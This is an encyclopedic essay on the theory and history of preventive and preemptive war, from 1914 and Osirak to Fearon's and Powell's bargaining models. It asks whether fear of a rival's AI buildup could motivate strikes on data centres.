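# Preventive and preemptive strikes: when states attack a rival's buildup first, and whether the reasoning extends to AI data centres

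## What preemptive and preventive attack mean

A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes its enemy is about to strike, and a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger when no strike is imminent. In both cases the attacker goes first and gives a defensive reason. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the usual example of preemption, and its bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is a common example of prevention. The United States announced in 2002 that it would not always wait for a threat to become imminent before using force, and it invaded Iraq the following year. The wars with Iran of 2025 and 2026 reopened the argument over when such attacks are rational, wise or lawful.

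Strategists in the United States and China now ask the same question about another kind of buildup, the data centres where companies develop artificial intelligence. If a government expected a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker, would it have the kind of reason to attack that governments have claimed for their strikes on reactors and armies?

### Fear of an attack and fear of weakness

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Striking First* (2006), a study that RAND, an American research organisation, wrote for the US Air Force after the 2002 announcement. *Striking First* separates the two kinds of attack by motive. A state attacks preemptively because it wants to strike first rather than second, and preventively because it wants to fight sooner rather than later.

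Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose that state A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against state B if A attacked today, and a 50 per cent chance if B attacked today. The gap of ten points is A's first-strike advantage: what A gains in its chance of winning by attacking instead of being attacked. Now suppose that B is arming fast, so that in five years A would have only a 30 per cent chance even if it attacked first. That drop of thirty points is a power shift, with B as the rising state and A as the declining one. The first-strike advantage gives A little reason to attack today unless it thinks B is about to move, because otherwise A can keep the option and use it next month. The power shift gives A a reason to attack even if B has no plans for war at all, and it would do so if the first blow were worth nothing. (RAND itself stretches "first-strike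 advantage" to cover both gaps, and counts political costs in it too. The narrower sense is easier to work with.)

In the 1950s the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter worried that American nuclear bombers on bases near the Soviet Union would tempt Moscow to destroy them in a crisis, before they could take off. He argued for a second-strike capability, meaning enough nuclear weapons would survive a first attack to retaliate. Both superpowers eventually built one by putting missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. When both sides have this capability, neither can expect to escape devastation by striking first, so most of the first-strike advantage disappears. The fear of decline remains, but acting on it becomes far more dangerous.

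The two motives also call for different evidence. A government considering preemption looks at forces that already exist and has to guess whether the other side means to use them, often within days. Troops moving to a border may be preparing to invade, defend or bluff. A government considering prevention has to forecast what a rival will be able to do years from now. RAND observes that beliefs about a rival's distant intentions usually rest on general theories about regimes, ideologies or the distribution of power, rather than on intelligence about its plans. In 1914 German leaders based their decision to go to war on the belief that Russia's industrial growth would soon make it too strong to defeat, though they overestimated that growth.

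For the same reason, an attack can be preemptive even if the enemy was never going to attack. The US Department of Defense reserved the word "preemptive" for attacks made on "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent. RAND considers this definition too narrow for analysis, and it surely is, since leaders in a crisis almost never have such evidence. A strict standard makes more sense in law, where imminence (the requirement that an expected attack be close) helps decide whether force counts as self-defence.

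### Why one operation can carry both labels

The July crisis of 1914 is the clearest case of preventive and preemptive motives mixing. Fear of Russia's future strength gave Germany a preventive motive. Generals across Europe also believed that attacking armies would overwhelm defending ones, so once the crisis had begun, Germany, Russia and France each had a reason to move before the others did. RAND's review of the scholarship therefore includes the First World War both in a list of eight preventive wars among major powers since 1792 and in the political scientist Dan Reiter's list of three preemptive wars since 1815.

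Preemptive and preventive attacks are also hard to tell apart when the danger lies mostly in the future but the chance to remove it by force seems about to end. This happened in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and again before the Osirak raid. The urgency resembled preemption, but the underlying fear was preventive. RAND treats the two as ends of a continuum, which it calls anticipatory attack, and says the choice of label may not matter much in such borderline cases.

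That is probably right for a military planner. It is less convincing once a government has to defend what it did, because international law has traditionally accepted truly preemptive attacks and usually rejected preventive ones. Every attacker therefore has an interest in calling its attack preemptive. The US and British governments described the 2003 invasion of Iraq that way. By RAND's definition, it would have been preemptive only if Iraq had seemed poised to launch an attack that the allies could not have preempted later. The foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray criticizes officials and many analysts for confusing uncontroversial preemption with controversial prevention.

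Two related kinds of attack are neither preemptive nor preventive. A state already at war may hit enemy forces before they can act, as the coalition did in 2003 when it disabled Iraqi communications to stop orders for missile launches. This is a choice about how to fight, made after the decision to go to war. A state may also attack another that it does not fear, simply because the other is weak at that moment.

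### Wars, limited strikes and sabotage

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines the term as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. On his account, the declining state fears weaker bargaining leverage, growing demands from its rival, and perhaps a later war on worse terms. He treats the dispute over any particular border or port as secondary.

RAND's definition is narrower because it requires the attacker to be trying to avoid a future attack on itself. RAND's opening chapter excludes Pearl Harbor on the grounds that Japan struck to clear the way for its own conquests in Southeast Asia. But Levy treats the same decision as a leading example of a desperate gamble by a state that expected to decline, and the list of preventive wars in RAND's second chapter includes it. The wider definition seems to fit AI better, because a government that feared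 a rival's AI might worry less about invasion than about having to accept whatever terms the rival later set.

Levy also prefers to speak of a preventive strategy rather than of preventive wars as a type, because wars have several causes and he can think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself. The order of events doesn't show whether an attack was preemptive or preventive either. Levy describes preemptors as not wanting war but feeling that they have no choice. Preventers want war in the short term but may still prefer that the other side appear to start it, as German leaders did in 1914 when they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

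A preventive war aims to defeat a rival or cut down its power generally. A limited preventive strike goes after a particular capability, such as a reactor, and the attacker hopes that matters will end there. According to Levy, strikes of this kind are most likely when a modest change in power would carry the rival over an important threshold, and the acquisition of nuclear weapons is the clearest one. The decision then depends on:

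- how likely the target is to hit back, and at what cost to the attacker;
- whether the strike would really degrade the capability and prevent the jump in power;
- how soon the target could rebuild.

The attacker only partly controls the scale of the fighting, because a limited strike can become an all-out war if the target answers with force. The size of an attack is also separate from its motive, so *Preemptive and Preventive War*, a taxonomy written after the attacks of September 2001, first classifies a use of force as preemptive or preventive, and then as a strike or a campaign.

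Sabotage is damage that the attacker tries to hide, or at least to be able to deny. Levy treats covert action as a different strategy from preventive war, as are building up arms, finding allies and reviving the economy, though all of them aim to prevent decline. RAND is more inclusive and counts the 1990 assassination of Gerald Bull as a small anticipatory attack. Bull was an engineer developing a "supergun" for Iraq that could have reached Israel. RAND also notes that wider fighting is less likely to follow when nobody is sure who carried out an attack.

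Karl Mueller, the first-named author of that RAND study, loosened the definition further in his chapter on AI for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He defines a preventive attack as any action a state takes, by armed force or "associated means" such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to eliminate a threat. This includes missile strikes, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats, but not normal peaceful competition. Mueller acknowledges that his definition is looser than the standard ones.

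The loose fit suits his purpose, which is to work out how a country might deter everything a rival could do to its AI industry, but it doesn't suit a decision about whether to bomb something. A kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction by missiles, bombs or drones, is hard to deny, and a victim that knows its attacker can retaliate. Covert sabotage may leave the victim unsure whom to blame, or unsure that anyone attacked it. A forecast that states will "attack" each other's AI projects could therefore come true through hacking alone, and would then be a poor guide to the chance of war. Levy's distinction between force and covert action is therefore worth keeping, even where a writer on AI has dropped it.

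### The machinery of AI

Compute usually means the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI systems, together with the data centres that house them. A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of networked computers, with the electricity supply and cooling they need. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Running the model to answer questions or carry out tasks also takes computing power, so the same kind of facility supports both research and everyday use. Mueller's account of the infrastructure also includes laboratories, chip factories and electric power. He lists the models, which are software, separately from the hardware.

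Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence would vastly exceed them at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and Mueller's is stricter than most. His AGI performs a broad range of complex tasks better or more efficiently than people do, and can improve itself. He argues that the risk of attack depends less on the actual rate of progress than on what leaders believe about it. He lists enthusiasts' hopes for the technology, including offensive power that no other state could resist, defences against even a large nuclear strike, and explosive economic growth. If a government believed a rival would gain such defences, it would expect to lose its second-strike capability, one of the gravest shifts in power a nuclear state could face.

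The side that is ahead may have this motive too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. Mueller also allows that a state that had reached AGI might attack to keep its lead.

How far the older cases apply to AI depends partly on whether it shifts power gradually or suddenly. Levy separates gradual shifts, such as economic growth, from sudden ones, such as a new weapon or a large arms purchase. AI might produce either. Kreps and colleagues also stress, in the introduction to their edited volume, that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply entangled. An outside observer can therefore infer much less about military purpose from a data centre than from a column of tanks.

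### Where the disagreements lie

Some theorists hold that striking first can be rational. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a short teaching page, explains that a declining state may prefer a destructive war now, which it can win on good terms, to peace later on bad terms. A negotiated settlement should be better for both sides, but the rising state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the bargain once it is stronger. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

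Other writers accept that logic in theory but think acting on it is usually a mistake. Levy quotes Bismarck, who likened preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". On this view, leaders exaggerate the danger and underestimate the harm from the war they are about to start.

Others hold that preventive attack is nearly always forbidden, even when the calculation favours it. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2004) notes that President Truman called such wars "weapons of dictators" and held that a free democracy like the United States had no place for them. He took this position while the Soviet Union was building its own nuclear arsenal, so following the rule meant letting a rival arm. People who share this view commonly allow preemption against an imminent attack, but disagree about how close the attack must be.

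Part of the disagreement is moral, and history can't settle it, but much of it is factual. One question is whether an attack was really coming in the cases where the attacker said so. Another is whether destroying a weapons programme caused a lasting delay, or whether the target rebuilt within a few years and with more determination. A third is why some states that could have struck did not. Britain let the United States overtake it, and Washington let first the Soviet Union and then China acquire the bomb. Fear of retaliation, doubt that the strike would work, and moral scruple may each explain this restraint, and some would apply more than others to an attack on computing hardware. The last question is whether the rising side can make a promise of restraint that its rival has good reason to believe.

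## The case that striking first can be rational

Promises matter this much because, without a problem with promises or information, it is hard to see why two sensible governments would ever fight. Wars kill people and destroy property, and both sides know this beforehand. They could have agreed at the start on whatever settlement the fighting produces, and kept everything the war destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon called this the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and found that most of the usual explanations don't solve it. An explanation has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal they both preferred to war, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting or feared a rival's growth.

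### What war wastes

In Fearon's illustration, two people have $100 to divide, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70.

Now suppose A and B are states, and A has probability p of winning a war between them. Let a and b be their respective losses from fighting, measured as shares of what is in dispute. A will accept any share above p − a, and B will accept any division that gives A less than p + b. The bargaining range between those two points has width a + b, the two states' combined losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

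Unequal strength shifts the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting, but doesn't eliminate it. If one of the two people had an 80 per cent chance of winning the $100, that person would insist on more than $60, and the other would accept any amount above zero. An unequal balance of power therefore doesn't explain a war by itself.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this result and thinks none of them is especially strong. First, there is some true probability that one side would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes to gamble, so neither would prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half (he allows that Hitler may have been an exception). Third, the two sides can divide the prize finely, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere.

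In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that even the last of these is less important than it looks. Suppose two states, A and B, want an indivisible territory. A war would give it to A with some probability and to B otherwise, and destroy part of its value in the process. A lottery with the same odds would destroy nothing, so both should prefer the lottery. The problem is that the loser may refuse to hand the territory over.

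That leaves two broad reasons why rational states might fight. One is private information. In 1904 Japan knew much better than Russia how good the Japanese army was, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it meant to win. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. The British government had spent years unsure of what Hitler wanted, and it moved towards war as it became more certain. Better intelligence would not have prevented the war, because the more Britain learned about his aims, theclearer it became that it would rather fight him than satisfy him.

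### A preventive war in numbers

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state bargain year after year. Suppose they share a prize worth 1 every year forever, such as the revenue of a disputed province. Both value next year's prize at 0.9 times this year's (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/0.1 = 10 today. If they fight, the winner takes the entire stream from then on. A war costs the declining state 1, or one year's prize. The declining state's chance of winning is 0.7 this year and will be p from next year onwards.

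Fighting now gives the declining state a 0.7 chance of a stream worth 10, less the cost of the war:

0.7/0.1 − 1 = 6.

The value of peace comes in two parts. This year the rising state is weak and would like to avoid a war, so it may offer a great deal, but the most it can hand over is the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. From next year it is strong and will press its advantage. It will leave the declining state just enough to make fighting not worthwhile. A war next year would be worth p/0.1 − 1 to the declining state, so that is all the declining state can expect from next year on, and it discounts the amount by 0.9 because of the wait. Peace is therefore worth at most

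1 + 0.9 × (p/0.1 − 1).

If the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.3, peace is worth at most 2.8 and war is worth 6, so it fights. If the chance will fall only to 0.68, peace can be worth 6.22, so it doesn't fight. The two options are worth the same if the chance will fall to about 0.656.

At p = 0.3, both states could do better than war. Suppose fighting would reduce the rising state's payoff by 1, as it would the declining state's. With a 0.3 chance of winning this year, the rising state expects 0.3/0.1 − 1 = 2 from a war. Together the two states would get 8 out of a possible 10. A treaty that permanently gave the declining state 0.7 of the prize each year would be worth 7 to it and 3 to the rising state, so each would be better off by 1 than if they fought.

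The declining state rejects the treaty because it expects the rising state to demand a new division next year. By then the rising state will have a 0.7 chance of winning, and war will be worth 6 to it, compared with 3 under the treaty. The declining state would give way, because it could expect only 2 from fighting. Both governments can foresee this. The rising state would bind itself to the treaty if it could, to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, but there is no court or police force to enforce the treaty.

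Fearon adds that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting next year over any new demand, its bargaining power wouldn't fall and it would have no need to attack now. But its rival wouldn't believe that threat, because next year the declining state will be better off giving way than fighting.

The derivation rests on a good many assumptions:

- Each state acts as a single decision-maker and values its share in simple proportion to its size.
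- The prize stays the same size every year, and the two can divide it in any way.
- Both know the chances of winning, the costs and the coming shift.
- The shift happens once, for certain, and neither side controls it. (Later models let the rising state choose its own buildup.)
- The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for ever, and the loser never recovers.
- The war's cost is the same whenever the war happens.
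- The rising state can't pay more than the current year's prize in advance.
- It makes the demands, and the declining state can only accept or fight.
- Nobody outside can enforce an agreement.

The threshold of 0.656 depends heavily on Fearon's assumption that the rising state makes the demands after the shift. If the declining state could set the terms instead, it would have to leave the rising state only what a war would bring, (1 − p)/0.1 − 1, and could keep the rest. The same arithmetic then puts the threshold at about 0.456, so the declining state would accept a fall of 24 points before it fought, compared with between four and five points under Fearon's assumption. A fall to 0.3 leads to war in either version. The more robust result is therefore that a large enough drop leads to war however bargaining skill is divided between the two states.

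Patience matters too, in a direction that may be surprising. Fearon's general condition for war is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the discount factor, c is the declining state's cost of war, and p₁ and p₂ are the *rising* state's chances of winning before and after the shift. The more a government cares about the future, the smaller the shift that provokes it. If the declining state valued next year's prize at only half of this year's, an immediate war would be worth 0.7/0.5 − 1 = 0.4, less than the single year's prize that the rising state could hand over at once, and it would never attack. Preventive war, on this account, is the policy of far-sighted governments.

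Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not because it fears an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would have had great leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it was never going to invade. Jack Levy's wider definition of preventive war rests on the same kind of fear, which is part of why writers on AI, including Fearon himself in 2025, have been drawn to the theory.

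Fearon also uses the example of 1914, when Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and that this would break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have avoided an attack by promising restraint, but such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Even a Russia with no wish to conquer anybody would have pushed a little further as it grew stronger and Austria gave way. Fearon thinks the fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it produced the war, since they seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down.

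In this theory, a rising state that can reliably transfer or limit the sources of its new strength may gain by doing so, because it avoids being attacked. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain something too.

### When neither side can afford to wait

In the preemptive case, neither state is declining. Suppose two equally matched states are making a one-time division of a prize worth 1. Whichever attacks first has a 0.65 chance of winning, and the other has a 0.35 chance. War costs each side 0.1.

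Each state can get 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 by attacking without warning, so it will only keep to a settlement that gives it at least that much. Together they need 1.10, but there is only 1 to share, so no division will satisfy both. This happens whenever the gain in winning chance from moving first exceeds the two sides' combined costs, here 0.30 against 0.20. If the attacker's chance were only 0.55 and the defender's 0.45, each side would need just 0.45, and any split that gave each between 0.45 and 0.55 would hold.

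Both states would still do better with an even split than with a war, despite the larger advantage. But Fearon argues that no such agreement enforces itself, because each side does better by breaking it first. He compares the two states to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't build trust between them, because the one who trusts wrongly may not survive to the next round.

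The result depends on what kind of advantage attacking gives. If it is a better chance of winning, a large advantage can leave no stable agreement possible. If it is only smaller losses than defending would bring, the range of stable agreements narrows but doesn't disappear. And if modern weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and stalemate less likely, war may become less attractive to governments that care most about survival.

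Fearon doubts that the extreme case has ever caused a war on its own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, he doesn't find them arguing that one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats settled. They had been at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage shrinks the bargaining range, so that other difficulties, such as bluffing or an issue that is hard to divide, are more likely to end in war. That seems right, and it means that a large first-strike advantage is best thought of as making an existing crisis dangerous.

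### Fear of the other side's fear

An older explanation for why crises get out of hand is that each side fears the other will strike first. A householder with a gun comes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but the burglar may think the householder is about to, and the householder may think the burglar thinks so. Each step gives both of them more reason to fire. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this reasoning could lead two rational players to fight, with a small initial danger growing through a "multiplier" effect.

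He gave each player a payoff of 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A successful surprise attack brings 0.5, and being taken by surprise brings −0.5. Peace is the best outcome for both, so these payoffs alone give neither a reason to attack. Then he added a known chance that each player will attack anyway, out of irrationality, by mistake, or because the other has misjudged what he wants.

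Suppose that this chance is 20 per cent on each side. Choosing peace is then worth 0.64 to each player, since peace will sometimes fail, and attacking is worth 0.4. Both still choose peace, and each can see that the other will. If the chance is 80 per cent on each side, choosing peace is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Schelling had been looking for a way that extra layers of suspicion could multiply the original danger. In this model they add nothing to it while the chance is below 50 per cent on both sides, but war is certain once the chance is above 50 per cent on even one side.

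The danger needed to make striking first rational depends on how much a surprise attack is worth. If a successful one brought 0.9 instead of 0.5, and being surprised meant losing 0.9, a 10 per cent chance of an unprovoked attack would be enough. The danger can also add up over time. If each player has a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake at every turn, and 14 turns remain, the total chance of a mistaken attack is about 51 per cent. Whoever moves first then attacks immediately, although the danger in any one turn is small.

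Schelling does find a real spiral when he drops the assumption that the players calculate. If fear makes the householder more likely to shoot, and the burglar becomes more frightened when he sees the householder's hand shaking, each man's fear increases the other's and a shooting becomes more likely. Later in the same chapter, Schelling gets a similar result for players who do calculate but rely on imperfect warning systems. The more one side fears an attack, the more sense it makes for that side to act on an alarm that may be false, which gives the other side more to fear.

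Fearon notes that Powell later denied that any such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. Schelling's calculation with known dangers fits Powell's view, but his model of unreliable warnings is harder to reconcile with it. The burglar story seems to describe people under strain. It may well describe a cabinet in a crisis better than a model of rational actors does, but it doesn't show that striking first is rational.

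Schelling also concluded, against ordinary military instinct, that a state may do well to visibly reduce its own ability to surprise its enemy, or even to pay for improvements to the enemy's warning system. He compared the two states to partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### One mechanism behind both

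Fearon treated preventive and preemptive wars as separate commitment problems, and added a third, which arises when states dispute something that is itself a source of power. Powell argued that all three come from the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

His reasoning starts from a state that is weak now and expects to be strong soon. To avoid a war it must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting today. It can give away everything on the table in the present. For the future it can only promise what will be left after it has taken as much as it could win by force, since nobody would believe a promise to accept less than that. If the two amounts together fall short of what the rival can get by fighting, the rival fights. Rearranged, the condition for war is that

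the discounted value of war to the rising state next year, minus its value this year, is greater than the total prize minus what both sides could get by fighting this year.

The right-hand side is what the two states would save by not fighting. In the numerical example, the whole stream is worth 10 and war is worth 6 to one side and 2 to the other, so peace saves them 2. If the declining state's chance falls to 0.3, war next year is worth 6 to the rising state, or 5.4 after discounting. That is 3.4 more than the 2 it could get by fighting this year. The shift of 3.4 exceeds the saving of 2, so war follows. The condition identifies shifts too large for any peaceful bargain to prevent war, so it gives the threshold of 0.456, the one that applies when the declining state has the upper hand in bargaining.

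Preemption fits this argument because waiting also changes the balance of power. A state that negotiates when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first. In the earlier example, that decision immediately lowers the state's chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.35, even though neither side has added any weapons.

The third case is territory whose loss would make the next demand harder to resist, such as the Golan Heights in 1967 or Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of the Finns' main reasons was that they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. On Fearon's reading, both sides wanted to avoid the war that followed.

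Such concessions don't always lead to war. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, the weaker side keeps conceding and nobody fights if each concession changes the military balance only slightly. War comes when a single concession, such as a mountain pass or a river line, makes the balance jump. How big the jump must be depends again on who has the bargaining power. In Powell's version, where a war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, any jump can cause a war between very patient states if the state demanding change dictates the terms. If its opponent dictates the terms and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the jump must be at least 11 points.

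Powell's unification is useful because it replaces a vague worry about "rising powers" with a comparison between the size of a power shift, which means little on its own, and what a war would destroy.

Powell also describes a reason for attacking that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Each side must keep paying for forces to deter the other, and if those costs never end, a war that removes the threat may be cheaper. In his model, when both states are very patient, at least one prefers war if it would destroy a smaller fraction of resources than the two spend on arms every year. President Eisenhower considered something like this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government", and that the country might then have to consider starting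 a war at the best moment. He evidently believed that deterrence would work, but he worried about paying for it indefinitely.

Another variant drops the assumption that the state is a single actor. If winning a war improves the ruling faction's chances of staying in office, that faction may choose to fight even when the country as a whole would do better from a settlement. Its domestic opponents could in principle dissuade it by promising to let it keep its share afterwards, but they can't commit to keeping that promise any better than a foreign state can. This explains how a rational leader might start a war, but not why the war would be rational for the country.

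### Slow decline and the great powers

Most historical changes in power are gradual. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), Colin Krainin extended the theory from large, rapid shifts to slow but persistent ones, and showed that these can also cause preventive wars.

In the earlier example, war costs each side 1 and the declining state has the upper hand in bargaining, so it will fight over a one-year decline only if its chance of winning falls by more than 24 percentage points. Now assume that its chance falls by ten points a year for five years, from 0.7 to 0.2, and then stays there. To keep the peace, the rising state hands over the entire prize in each of the first five years, which is worth about 4.1 today. After that, the rising state has a 0.8 chance of winning and insists on at least 7 of the 10 that the remaining years are worth. That leaves the declining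 state 3, which is worth about 1.8 today. Peace is therefore worth about 5.9 to the declining state and war today is worth 6, so it attacks, even though each year's decline is well below the 24-point threshold.

If the decline had stopped one year earlier, at 0.3, peace would have been worth slightly more than 6 and there would have been no war. But a fall to 0.3 in a single year does cause a war. Speed therefore still matters, because a slow decline gives the rising state more years to make concessions. Those concessions can't exceed what there is to share each year, so they can't make up for a decline that goes on long enough.

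In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that major wars are typically started by the state with the strongest military, when its leaders expect a deep and inevitable decline, rather than by a rising challenger. The strongest state has the best chance of winning now and the most to lose by waiting. Copeland distinguishes military power from economic power and from potential power, which includes population and territory that a state has yet to turn to military use. Germany in 1914 had a superb army, but Russia had far more people and land. He sees Hitler's war in a similar way, with German leaders expecting the Soviet Union to overtake them.

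Copeland also thinks the number of great powers matters. If there are several, a declining state must be clearly stronger than each of the others before it starts a general war, because it may have to fight more than one of them and even victory could leave it exhausted. A declining state with only one great-power rival may start such a war when it is merely equal or even somewhat weaker. When decline looks less steep, he expects leaders to take a harder line and accept a greater risk of stumbling into war, and he explains the Cuban missile crisis and other Cold War confrontations this way.

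The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, also found the motive to be widespread, judging that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". On 1914, Copeland holds that German leaders came to prefer a major war to a negotiated settlement, while Fearon sees a government that accepted a serious risk of war and hoped to avoid the damage it would bring. Outside the Cold War, Copeland's cases are all wars that took place, so they are good evidence that fear of decline often accompanies a great-power war but much weaker evidence of how often such fear leads to one.

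### When the theory makes a first strike likely

A preventive attack becomes more likely when:

- the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by a lot, compared with what a war would destroy, whether in one jump or through a decline that lasts for years;
- the declining state still has a good chance of winning now;
- war would be cheap for it relative to the stakes, which is rarely true against a rival with a second-strike capability;
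- a victory would settle the matter, so that the rival could not soon recover;
- its government cares a great deal about the distant future;
- the rising state can't offer enough today to make up for what it will take later;
- the rising state can't bind itself to restraint, or give up part of the source of its new strength;
- the thing in dispute would itself add sharply to the power of whoever holds it.

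A preemptive attack becomes more likely when:

- striking first improves the chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, or by enough to leave very little room for a settlement;
- each side believes that the other may attack regardless, through error or malice, and the danger is high enough to make waiting the worse choice;
- the crisis goes on for a long time, so that small dangers add up;
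- leaders react to fear by becoming readier to shoot, or to act on a warning that may be false.

A state may also attack when power is not shifting and it does not fear a surprise attack, if deterring its rival forever would cost more than a war to remove the threat.

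## The case that fear of decline is a poor reason for war

The case for a preventive attack rests on forecasts of how strong a rival will be, and what it will demand, years from now. By 1871 Otto von Bismarck had led Prussia through three wars in six years, but he came to doubt that anyone could make such forecasts well enough to act on them.

In a passage from his memoirs reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Bismarck recalls two times when the question arose of starting a probable war early, before the enemy could prepare better: the dispute with France over Luxembourg in 1867 and the crisis of 1875. He says he always opposed the idea, believing that even a victorious war was unjustified unless the enemy forced it on the country, and that "one cannot see the cards of Providence far enough ahead" to anticipate history. His view held up fairly well. War with France came in 1870, and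 Prussia won even though it had waited. After 1875, France and Germany didn't fight again until 1914.

Bismarck had earlier sounded more willing to strike first. *The War Scare of 1875*, a history of that crisis, quotes a speech to the German parliament in November 1871 in which he said that if a war "really cannot be avoided", the government has a duty to fight it when the sacrifice and risk are lowest. His model was Frederick the Great, who attacked in 1756 before the coalition against him was complete, a decision that almost destroyed Prussia, according to the same history. Bismarck may have meant the speech mainly as a warning to other powers. Still, his argument applies only if a future war is certain, and he wrote in his memoirs that nobody can establish that.

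Defenders of the commitment-problem theory reply, with good reason, that waiting is also a bet on the future. The declining state in the earlier example has a 0.7 chance of winning this year, and war now is worth 6 to it. Suppose nobody knows whether its chance will fall to 0.3 next year or stay at 0.7. If the rising state will set the terms of later bargains, peace is worth at most 2.8 with the decline and 6.4 without it, so war is the better choice once the decline is more than 11 per cent likely. If the declining state will set the terms, peace is worth at most 4.6 with the decline and 8.2 without it, and war is the better choice only once the decline is more than 61 per cent likely.

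The theory doesn't require leaders to be certain of decline. But a leader who thinks decline is 40 per cent likely should attack under one version of the theory and wait under the other. To tell which version applies, the leader would have to know how bargaining will go years ahead. The calculation also treats the losses from the war as known. Bismarck's objection is strongest where forecasts are biased as well as uncertain, as Germany's were in 1914.

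### A rising state can hold itself back

Another objection concerns the rising state. In the usual model, it grows stronger and waits to see whether its rival will attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why it wouldn't give up some of its future strength instead, since it too would rather avoid war.

In each of his model's two periods, one state proposes how to divide territory and military resources, and the other accepts or fights. The resources each side holds after the first period determine its chance of winning in the second. If both sides know everything relevant, war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. By giving up resources now, the rising state reduces what it can demand later, so the other state does not have to trust its promises.

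In the earlier example, the rising state expects only 2 from a war this year. It could do better by handing over this year's prize and limiting its growth, so that its rival's chance of winning falls only to about 0.66 rather than 0.3. The declining state would then get about 6, as much as it would from fighting, and the rising state would keep about 4.

States have made bargains of this kind. In the eighteenth century the French foreign minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War the United States announced that it would build a navy "second to none", and its economy was large enough to do it. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it agreed to limits along with Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and the treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal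 and Steel Community of 1951 went further by putting French and German production of the two main materials of war under a common authority, which could monitor and fine both countries. This allowed Germany's economy to keep growing without France having to fear secret rearmament.

Chadefaux also cites the 1772 partition of Poland, in which Austria received territory to make up for Russia's gains against Turkey. That bargain kept the peace between the great powers by taking land from a third country.

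These cases show that states negotiate over power, but they are weaker evidence that such negotiations prevent wars, because Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without a treaty. Chadefaux argues that the number of cases is much larger than the number recorded, because a state that expects a new fleet to alarm its neighbours may never build it. This is plausible but very hard to check.

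He is also clear about when the remedy fails:

- The source of power may not come in small enough pieces. A state can't acquire half of its first nuclear weapon, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it becomes the vulnerable party.
- The source of power may be valuable for its own sake. A government can scrap warships without making its people poorer, but China might not be willing to slow its economy to reassure its neighbours.
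- Weakness towards one rival is weakness towards all of them. A state that disarms to satisfy a declining neighbour may lose more in its dealings with a third country than it saves by avoiding the war.
- Domestic politics may punish restraint or undo it. After the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a further naval agreement in 1930, which the army and many right-wing politicians saw as treason, he was the target of an assassination attempt. A later government may also drop what an earlier one agreed.

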